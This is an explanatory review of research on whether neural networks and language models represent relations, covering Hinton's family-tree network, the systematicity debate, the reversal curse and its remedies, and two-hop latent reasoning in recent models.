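# Relational intelligence: whether AI systems can model relationships as distinct from isolated information

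## What it means to model a relationship and not only separate facts

Relational intelligence, in the technical sense, is an AI system's ability to represent how things are related, such as who is whose parent, which step must come before which, and who may know what. This differs from holding information about each thing separately. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a program that only counts words represents them identically. To tell them apart, a system has to keep track of who bit whom.

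A system can often answer questions about a relationship correctly without modeling it. Dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, so a program that always names the dog as the biter will usually be right. Because correct answers alone do not show whether a system represents the relation, researchers on the subject have put much of their work into finding questions on which guessing fails. The phrase "relational intelligence" can also mean skill in human relationships, which is how Slaughter and Thompson use it in *The intelligence that AI is missing*.

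### Entities, relations and procedures

An entity is anything that can stand in a relation, such as a person or a machine. A relation is a way in which two or more entities stand to one another, with a distinct role for each. "Parent of" has a role for the parent and a role for the child, and exchanging the two people turns a true statement into a false one. The number of roles is the relation's arity. "Parent of" has arity two. "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", an example from Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, has arity three, and logicians write it as I(a, b, c), where the order of the letters shows who fills which role. (Arity belongs to the relation. How many items a reasoner must hold together in one step is a separate quantity, relational complexity.)

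Databases often store relations between two entities as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Ann, parent of, Bob). A relation with three roles, such as Ann introducing Bob to Carol, does not fit into one triple. The usual remedy is to treat the introduction as an entity and record a separate triple for each person's role in it. Storing relations on a large scale is no longer hard. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes collections that software extracted from over 50 million documents, with more than 900 million entities and other nodes and 5.9 billion links between them.

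What a bare list of triples lacks is inference. Some relations have properties that allow a reasoner to derive facts that nobody has entered:

| Property | What follows | Family example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | From R(a, b), R(b, a) | If Ann is married to Carl, Carl is married to Ann |
| Inverse | From R(a, b), S(b, a) | If Ann is the parent of Bob, Bob is the child of Ann |
| Transitive | From R(a, b) and R(b, c), R(a, c) | If Ann is an ancestor of Bob and Bob of Dora, Ann is an ancestor of Dora |

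Modelling a relation includes correctly representing which properties it lacks, such as transitivity or symmetry. "Parent of" is not transitive, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. "Brother of" is not symmetric, since Eve is Bob's sister if Bob is her brother, though it can look symmetric in a family of boys. A system that stores only (Ann, parent of, Bob) cannot answer whose child Bob is. It also needs either the rule that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of" or a separate entry for (Bob, child of, Ann).

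In a procedure, some steps must come before others because the later steps depend on the results of the earlier ones. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order. If one step must come before a second, and the second before a third, then the first must come before the third; these requirements never form a loop, and some pairs of steps can go in either order. To bake a cake, one has to weigh the ingredients before mixing them, mix them before baking, and heat the oven before baking. Heating the oven can come first, second or third, so these four steps have three valid orders. A system that has memorised one recipe can recite a valid order without representing which steps can be swapped without ruining the cake. Gao and colleagues, following a standard classification from education research, distinguish procedural knowledge from factual knowledge, such as the capital of France.

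A shortcut is a cue that lets a model give the right answer without using the relation. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) gives the example of "wheel" and "car". A language model may correctly label the pair as part and whole only because the words often appear together.

### Hinton's family trees

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activity of units below it, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In an early study of relations in neural networks, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) tested whether such a network could discover the features behind a set of relations when nothing in its input displayed them.

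Geoffrey Hinton drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Using twelve relations, from "father" and "wife" to "nephew" and "niece", the trees yield 104 triples, each made up of a person, a relation and a second person. The network was given the first person and the relation and trained to produce the second person. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, the correct output was to activate the units for both of Colin's aunts. The network had 24 input units for people, 12 for relations and 24 output units. Each person had a single input unit, so the input did not make any person more similar to one relative than to another. Between the input and output were three layers of hidden units, whose activity the task does not prescribe. The first of these layers had only six units for people, so each of the 24 people had to be represented by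 six numbers.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the triples, in 1,500 passes, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right when it started from one set of random weights, and three when it started from another. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reported correct answers on all four. Four questions are a very small test, but these were hard for any method that relies on which names occur together. In each question, the first person had appeared in training with other people but never with the correct answer, so the direct correlations favored wrong answers.

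The weights of the hidden units were more informative than the score. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had similar representations, and what the network learned from one tree carried over to the other. No unit for people encoded sex. Hinton attributed this to the twelve relation words, each of which already fixes the sex of the answer, and one of the units for relations did encode sex. He called the resulting rules micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relation holds between people of the same age, then the second person is old. One such rule applies to many triples, including triples that the network has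 never received.

The network could complete a triple only when given its first two terms. Hinton would have preferred completion from any two, but that needed a larger network and slower learning. The network also generalised poorly when many triples were missing from its training. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a method that generalised better on family relationships than any published before it. A deeper problem, which Hinton acknowledged, was that the network represented each person one way as the first term and another way as the second. If John in "John hit Mary" and John in "Mary divorced John" are different patterns of activity, something else has to establish that they are the same person.

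### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Two years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) built a general objection to neural networks, as theories of the mind, around this kind of gap. Their premise is that mental abilities come in related groups, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist might memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that the same is true of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, they expected, can also learn to choose the picture with the triangle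 larger than the square.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the ability to think "John loves Mary" comes with the ability to think "Mary loves John" because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A symbolic system stores and manipulates expressions built from these parts, such as L(j, m), so it can also form L(m, j). A neural network may represent "John loves Mary" as a pattern of activity in which nothing corresponds to John. They used Hinton's units as one example. If "John as the one who loves" is a basic feature, it is no more related to "John as the one loved" than to "has a handle", and a network could acquire one of the two features about John without the other.

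Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, but they objected that networks do not explain systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a tiny language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly, but nothing about a lookup table explains why it has all four entries rather than just three.

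The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. In his example, retold in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine has symbols for John, Mary and loving, but its program writes "John loves Mary" and blocks "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a program needs an extra restriction, whereas a network needs extra work to behave systematically. That seems right, but it weakens the original claim to one about what each kind of system does by default.

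Other critics argued that human thought is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, or that more elaborate networks can be systematic. Paul Smolensky, for example, proposed networks that combine a vector for each role with a vector for whatever fills it.

### Lake and Baroni's reply

In the best-known recent reply, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Some words named colours: "dax" was red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Others set the number or order of the circles. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" meant blue and then red, the reverse of the word order. Participants studied 14 examples and then worked out 10 new instructions, some longer than any they had studied. They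 gave exactly the right row 80.7% of the time.

The network was a small transformer, the design behind present language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated language, so remembering a word's meaning from an earlier task didn't help. During the test, the weights stayed fixed and the network received the 14 examples with each new instruction. The best network from ten training runs was always right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, very close to the human figure. This closeness was partly by design, because the training answers included typical human errors at about the rates people had made them.

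One established benchmark gives a network a single example of the command "jump" and then tests it on combinations such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer failed on 99.27% of these, while a second network of the same design, trained with Lake and Baroni's method, failed on 0.22%. This second network still failed every time the correct output was longer than those in training, and it also failed on some new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task is of the same kind as the training tasks.

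The main dispute since then has been over how wide that kind is. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation tasks combined instruction rules in a way that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word carries which rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the 14 study examples and generated 100 new instructions at random. The network always handled 51 of them correctly and always got another 25 wrong, no matter which words stood for which colours. It could learn a word that repeats a colour two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one that repeats it once or nine times.

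Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, judges that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has lost much of its force, citing Lake and Baroni's result and the progress of large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that it stands. They are partly answering different questions, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation, which no test score can supply. The evidence about behaviour is clearer. A standard network can learn to behave systematically through training, but this behaviour can stop abruptly at the edge of what the training covered. One cannot tell from a system's design whether it will treat a given relation systematically, so one has to test the trained system.

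### Where language models keep facts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next, so it favours whatever improves the prediction. That may be a representation of who is whose parent or a statistical link between two names.

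A model can draw on facts stored in its weights during training or on facts given in the prompt. Gao and colleagues summarise the known weaknesses of each source. A model may be able to recall a fact in its weights from one end of the relation but not from the other. Such facts are also hard to extract unless the training text presented them in varied forms, and hard to change without side effects. Models use facts in a long prompt unevenly and lose them when the session ends. A model can therefore handle a relation well when the prompt supplies the facts and badly when it has to recall them. Lake and Baroni's test examined only the use of facts in the prompt.

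A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions. The position's vector produces a query, the earlier vectors produce keys, and the better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier position's content flows in. Another component then transforms each vector separately. In "the dog bit the man", the vector at "man" can therefore carry the information that a dog did the biting. The vectors at each layer and position are the model's internal representations.

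A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before it produces a token. Reasoning done entirely within these layers is called latent reasoning. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, relaxes the limit because each step becomes part of the model's input. To find Ann's maternal grandmother, for example, a model may first write down who Ann's mother is and then look for that woman's mother. Results with and without a chain of thought can differ greatly, so researchers have to specify whether a test allows one.

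### Four tests of whether a model uses a relation

A model that uses a relation should be able to apply it to unseen entities. Someone who understands "parent of" can reason about two people with invented names without remembering any facts about them. Lake and Baroni's network had to use a colour word in combinations after being shown it only on its own. Accuracy should also not depend on which new entity is used. When Goodale and Mascarenhas varied the new colour in a single instruction, the network's accuracy ranged from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, although nothing in the task distinguishes the two colours. It is hard to ensure that test items are new, as the overlap that Woydt and colleagues found shows, and it is harder with models trained on much of the internet.

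Performance should also hold up when shortcuts are removed. The experimenter finds cues that correlate with the right answer and breaks the correlation, for example by offering wrong answers that appear with "car" as often as "wheel" does, or by asking about a man who bit a dog. Hinton's held-out triples did this almost by accident. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the cue. The test covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

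A model that draws on a relation should answer consistently when the relation is reworded. It should treat "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Bob's mother is Ann" alike because they state the same fact, but its answer should change if Ann and Bob swap roles. *FramingQA* (2026) applies this idea to questions by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the wording, from "Is this A?" to "This is A, correct?", or from "is" to "is not". Consistency alone is not enough, because a model can be consistently wrong.

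The remaining test is whether changing a model's internal representation of a relation changes its answer as predicted. Finding information about the relation inside the model is not enough, as Gawin's study shows. He trained a simple classifier on vectors from BERT, an early language model from Google, for 3,600 pairs of concepts. The classifier could tell whether a pair stood in a relation of category, of part and whole, or of function with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. But pairs with the same relation did not lie close together among BERT's vectors until he had trained BERT itself on the task. The classifier could therefore extract the relation even though BERT had not organised its representations by it, and the result does not show whether BERT used the information.

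Activation patching tests what a part of a network does by replacing that part's internal state with its state from another input. Suppose one prompt reads "Ann is Bob's mother. Carla is Dan's mother. Bob's mother is", and a second prompt swaps Ann and Carla. The two prompts contain the same words, but the correct continuation is "Ann" for the first and "Carla" for the second. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves the vector at one layer and position. Then the researcher runs the first prompt, replaces the vector at the same place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer switches from Ann to Carla, the patched vector carried information that the model uses to choose between them.

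Researchers usually measure the size of the effect. Let d be the model's score for "Carla" minus its score for "Ann". The effect of the patch is then

(d with patch − d on first prompt) / (d on second prompt − d on first prompt),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it produces the full change.

What a researcher can learn from a patch depends on where it is made. Just before the output, the vector at the final position already holds the chosen answer, so patching it will flip the reply without revealing anything about mothers. A patch in the opening sentences is more informative because the researcher can then vary the question. If the vector there encodes whose mother Carla is, the patch should change the reply about Bob but not a reply about a third family in the same prompt. If the patch has no effect, the information may still be present, since other positions may hold copies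 of it. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside researchers have for models whose weights are public. For most commercial models, they have to rely on tests of behaviour.

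## The reversal curse: whether a learned fact can be read in both directions

A person who remembers that Ann is Bob's mother can usually also name Ann's child. Language models of 2023 often could not do this with facts from their training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often failed when a question started from B and asked for A, a failure they called the reversal curse. "A is B" is shorthand for any fact with a valid inverse, such as "A is the mother of B".

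### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities in their main experiment, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. GPT-4 wrote pairs of a name and a description, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, by continuing its training on these sentences.

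When a question followed the training order, the model produced the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% for descriptions and 0.0% for names. In reversed questions that gave a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a model from Meta's Llama family failed in the same way, as did a small GPT-3 trained on 40,000 sentences instead of about 3,600.

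In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders do not know which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. Llama models without such privacy training showed the same kind of gap.

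### Why training in one order can leave the other unchanged

When a model trains on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it learns to predict "Mary" after text that mentions Tom Cruise and his mother. Because her name comes last, the model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from text that mentions her, which it would need to do to answer a question about her son.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a transformer with one layer. Such a model stores its knowledge in a table Y. The entry Y(B, A) measures how strongly the word A in the context supports B as the next word, and Y(A, B) is a separate entry for the opposite direction. Suppose the training text has A before B. Let p be the probability that the model gives to B, and β the share of its attention that falls on A.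 One small training step then changes the two entries as follows:

change in Y(B, A) = (step size) × β(1 − p)

change in Y(A, B) = 0

The link from A to B grows until p is close to 1. The link from B to A does not change, because B was not in the context when the model made its prediction. For a text of just two words, with all entries starting at zero, the probability of A given B remains 1/V, a random guess from a vocabulary of V words, however long training continues. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a similar result for another simplified model, in which training on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse at zero.

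Large models have many layers and use the same weights for different words, so an update that strengthens the link from A to B could in principle also strengthen the link from B to A. Berglund and colleagues note that it would make sense for the update to also put information about A into the representation of B. But the update depends only on the current prediction, not on later questions. Their probability measurements suggest that little useful information carried over to the reverse link in GPT-3.

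The same models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes three worked examples and a statement in one order, then asked for the other order. Every model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. Both names are in the input, so attention can match "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the question to her name in the statement and retrieve the name paired with it. This operation is the same for every pair of names, so a model can learn it from all of its training text, whereas recalling a fact from the weights requires a link for that particular fact.

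### Separating word order from the meaning of "inverse"

A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may not have learned that "son of" is the inverse of "mother of" for a male child, or it may have learned this and still be unable to recall the fact from her name. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small models from scratch on text about invented families, so they controlled every sentence in the training data.

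Each person had a name made of three invented words. Some relations came in inverse pairs, such as father and son, and others were symmetric, such as friend. Zhu and colleagues also treated "brother" as symmetric, although it is not. Each family also included a fact about someone's job. The text stated each relation in both forms for the training families ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"), but in only one form for 500 evaluation families. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions, using only the training families.

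They then asked three sets of questions. Memorised questions tested facts that the text stated about the evaluation families. Implied questions tested facts that the text implied but did not state. After reading that A is the father of B, the model had to name A's son. Questions about unseen entities used names that had never appeared in training and put the known fact in the prompt. For example, the model had to complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" with A.

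With 2,000 training families, the models reached more than 95% on implied questions but stayed near zero on unseen people. Accuracy on unseen people rose abruptly above 2,000 families for sentence completion and above 20,000 for question answering. Completion passed 95%, and question answering reached about 85%. Even models with two layers reached about 85% on completion. Zhu and colleagues also continued the training of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text. Its completion accuracy on inverse relations rose from 6.0% to 37.5% after 30,000 families and to 98.9% after 50,000. On a rule that combines two facts, that a father's father is a grandfather, the models trained from scratch needed 100,000 families to reach even 47.6%.

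Accuracy also rose as the wording became more varied. Zhu and colleagues kept the number of families at 10,000 and changed the number of paragraph templates, each of which described a family in a different mix of phrasings. On inverse relations, accuracy for unseen people was 13.5% with one template, 30.2% with three, 66.6% with five and 95.0% with ten. Accuracy on symmetric relations rose from 18.7% to 97.0%. Each extra template also added another paragraph about every family, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

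Accuracy on implied questions showed the opposite trend, falling below 5% as the number of families grew to 200,000. Accuracy on memorised questions also fell, which suggests that a model of fixed size could not store all the additional names. A model that has lost the fact that A is the father of B cannot derive who A's son is. Adding layers restored much of the accuracy. The models trained on more families therefore seem to have learned a general rule but lost facts to which they could have applied it.

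It is less clear how much the rule depends on the meaning of "son". The prompts about unseen people contain very few names, so a model can complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" by giving the other name. This shortcut works equally well for friends. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching may solve some of these questions. A prompt that also named B's uncle would be a harder test, because the model would have to choose between two other names.

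Their comparison of forward and reverse questions is more informative, because it varies the order and the relation independently. Suppose that the text about a family states only "A is the father of B":

| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation | Follows the order of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | No | Yes | Higher |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Yes | Higher |
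| Who is the father of B? | A | No | No | Far lower |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Yes | No | Far lower |

The models did far worse on questions that reversed the order of the training text, whether or not the questions needed the inverse relation. Within each order, they scored about the same on symmetric relations, such as "friend", as on inverse relations. If they had failed because they did not know that "son" reverses "father", they should have had no trouble with "friend". For jobs, the training text used both orders, "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef", and the gap between orders almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues conclude that predicting text from left to right, rather than not understanding inverses, causes most of the failure, and the evidence within their experiment supports this well.

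Zhu and colleagues also compared their models with a diffusion language model. Such a model learns by restoring randomly hidden words, and it can use the text on both sides of a gap. It writes by filling in a row of gaps over several steps, in any order. On memorised questions about people, its accuracy was almost the same in both directions, averaging about four points higher in reverse. The comparison was small, and they draw only a qualitative conclusion because their method for fine-tuning the diffusion model was still immature.

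### Evidence from larger models

Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the forward and reverse tests on models that had already trained on ordinary text. Jeon and colleagues come closer. They fine-tuned five models with 4 to 8 billion weights on facts in one order only and then asked about them in both. For T-REx, a collection of facts about entities, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

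| Model | Type | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen 3.5, a reasoning model, did no better than the others. Dream may do worse than LLaDA because its developers built it from a left-to-right model.

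The ability to look both ways only partly explains the advantage of diffusion models. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to fill a gap before B, but the reverse question puts the gap after B. Jeon and colleagues show that a one-layer model can use the same stored link in both cases if a word's position affects only how much attention it receives, not the content it passes on. When they changed only how the model encodes position, its accuracy on reversed questions about ten-token sequences was 99.8% with the most favourable method, 43.1% with RoPE (the usual method in current models) and 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the content. A one-layer left-to-right model got none right.

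There is also evidence that order does not fully explain the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on the question "Who is A's parent?" It answered that question correctly 92.0% of the time, but scored 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?", so a diffusion model can have a large reversal gap too. Order is a poor explanation for its accuracy of only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which still goes from A to B. The model seems to have failed to connect "child" with "parent", but much of this failure may come from the narrow fine-tuning. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on each of the other three questions in turn, the model scored between 83% and 95% on the question it had practised and below 50% on all the rest.

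Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, challenge the claim about order by showing that left-to-right prediction does not by itself rule out learning to reverse facts. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on invented facts but gave each entity its own single vector instead of a name made of words. The models saw the facts about one group of entities in both directions and those about another group in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. Models with 1 to 18 layers mostly succeeded, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct answer among the model's guesses.

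Wang and Sun suggest that the reversal curse stems from how models represent names. A model represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing ensures that the two representations match. Hinton's family-tree network had the same weakness. Similar names also activate overlapping parts of a model's network, so learning about one person disturbs what the model stores about another.

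These findings are compatible with a narrower version of Zhu and colleagues' main result. A left-to-right model with ordinary names gets no direct training on the reverse link and usually fails to learn it from examples of other facts. A better representation of entities might let it do so.

### Remedies

Most remedies supply the missing direction during training, which the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) identifies as the common aim of the methods it covers. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. They keep the words of each name in their normal order, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes, roughly, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". The model then has to predict Tom Cruise after reading his mother's name. With the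 same total computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare even on the whole internet.

Rewording a fact helps a model answer reversed questions only if it changes the order of the name and the description. The 30 wordings in Berglund and colleagues' experiment all kept the same order, and they did not improve answers to reversed questions. In Zhu and colleagues' models, varied wording helped with learning the general rule, but the gap between the two directions closed only for jobs, where the text used both orders.

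Other methods change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

 

Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse depends on which words are blanked out in training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a left-to-right model on pairs of sentences, in which a copy with a blank came before the complete sentence. After reading "[blank] is B", the model had to produce "A is B", so it had to predict A after seeing B. On invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 45.0%. BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a blank, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out A, both scores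 dropped to 0%, so even for BERT, access to both sides was not enough without practice at predicting A.

A model that can reverse a fact may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states behind "A is B" and its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seem to have learned two entries where a person would have one, although this test could have missed a more complicated connection between them. Separate entries also make it harder to correct a model's facts after training, because, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, an edit can change the forward answer and leave the reverse answer as it was.

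### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

The gap is much smaller in recent commercial models, but it has not vanished. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context. For a sentence about where the band Oasis played their first gig, the direct question asks for the venue and the reverse question asks for the band. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference.

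These figures are not directly comparable with the near-zero scores in the fine-tuning experiments. A well-known fact probably appears on the web in both orders, so a frontier model may have learned each direction separately. The nine-point gap measures how often learning the two directions separately was not enough. It does not show that newer models can reverse a fact they were trained on in only one order, and Qwen 3.5's score of zero suggests that at least some of them cannot.

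With a chain of thought, GPT-5's gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. A simpler possible explanation for the multiple-choice result is that a model checks where each listed band, including Oasis, first played, which uses only the forward link. A chain of thought may allow the same procedure if the model first lists candidate bands. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that the extra steps help the model find the stored answer directly, because each question concerns a single fact and the steps helped far less with facts the model had not stored. But checking candidates also requires a stored forward fact, so both explanations fit the smaller benefit for facts the model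 had not stored.

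## Two-hop questions: combining facts that were learned separately

A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model needs to know that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that the element with atomic number 86 is radon. This is a two-hop question because the first fact leads to a bridge entity, the number 86, and the second leads from there to the answer. The question does not name the bridge entity, so the model has to find it. If f maps a person to their age at death and g maps an atomic number to its element, the answer is g(f(Tesla)).

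With a chain of thought, a model can write down "86" and then recall which element has that number. Without one, it has to do both lookups in the right order in a single pass through its layers. If a model stores Tesla's age in its 20th layer and the names of the elements in its 10th, it finds 86 only after passing the layer that could have turned 86 into radon.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap, which is how often models that know both halves of a question still get the combination wrong. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% for one with 405 billion, but it did not improve above 70 billion. Written reasoning narrowed the gap, which was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, though the two may differ in other ways too.

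### Right answers without the bridge entity

Early tests of latent two-hop reasoning, in which the model writes out no steps, often used questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. But many texts mention the song and Yoko Ono together, so a model can link the two directly and skip Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, conclude from earlier work that memorised answers can explain most, though not all, of the success on questions about the real world. Memorisation is hard to rule out by searching the training data, because the data are so large and the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

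Other shortcuts come from the way a question is built. If most of the answers in a test are the same few countries, a model can score well by naming a common one. A description can also be so familiar that it works as a name. "The 17th US president" practically means Andrew Johnson, so asking when the 17th president was born is closer to a one-hop question. The Tesla question is better in these respects, because few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together and there are more than a hundred elements to guess from.

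Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which word it would produce. When the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even when the year was right. The name could have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot read, but a second decoding method gave similar results.

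The model seems to use the direct route mostly where a simple one exists. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well a single fixed shift, the same for every item in a task, could move the input's vector to the answer's. The better this worked, the weaker the trace of the bridge entity, and this relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Both routes produced correct answers. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it had both a true two-hop route and a shortcut for the same kind of question.

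### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided these shortcuts by inventing the facts. They made up 693 sets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on these facts, each worded 30 ways. To give the models practice at the task, the training data for 450 of the sets also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 sets, the models learned only the two separate facts and were then tested on the two-hop question.

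The models recalled the separate facts and mostly answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. Llama and Qwen, the only two models for which the researchers could measure probabilities, assigned the correct city hardly more probability than a city from a different question.

Storing the facts in the wrong order across the models' layers does not seem to explain the failures, since accuracy should have been around 50% if the order were random. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training only Llama's lower layers on the first facts and only its middle layers on the second facts, but the model still failed. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

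The result changed when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala, and then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 collections of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, roughly a third of what it could have answered by combining every pair of facts it recalled. Because no text had linked Nadia to Odersky, the model must have combined the two facts.

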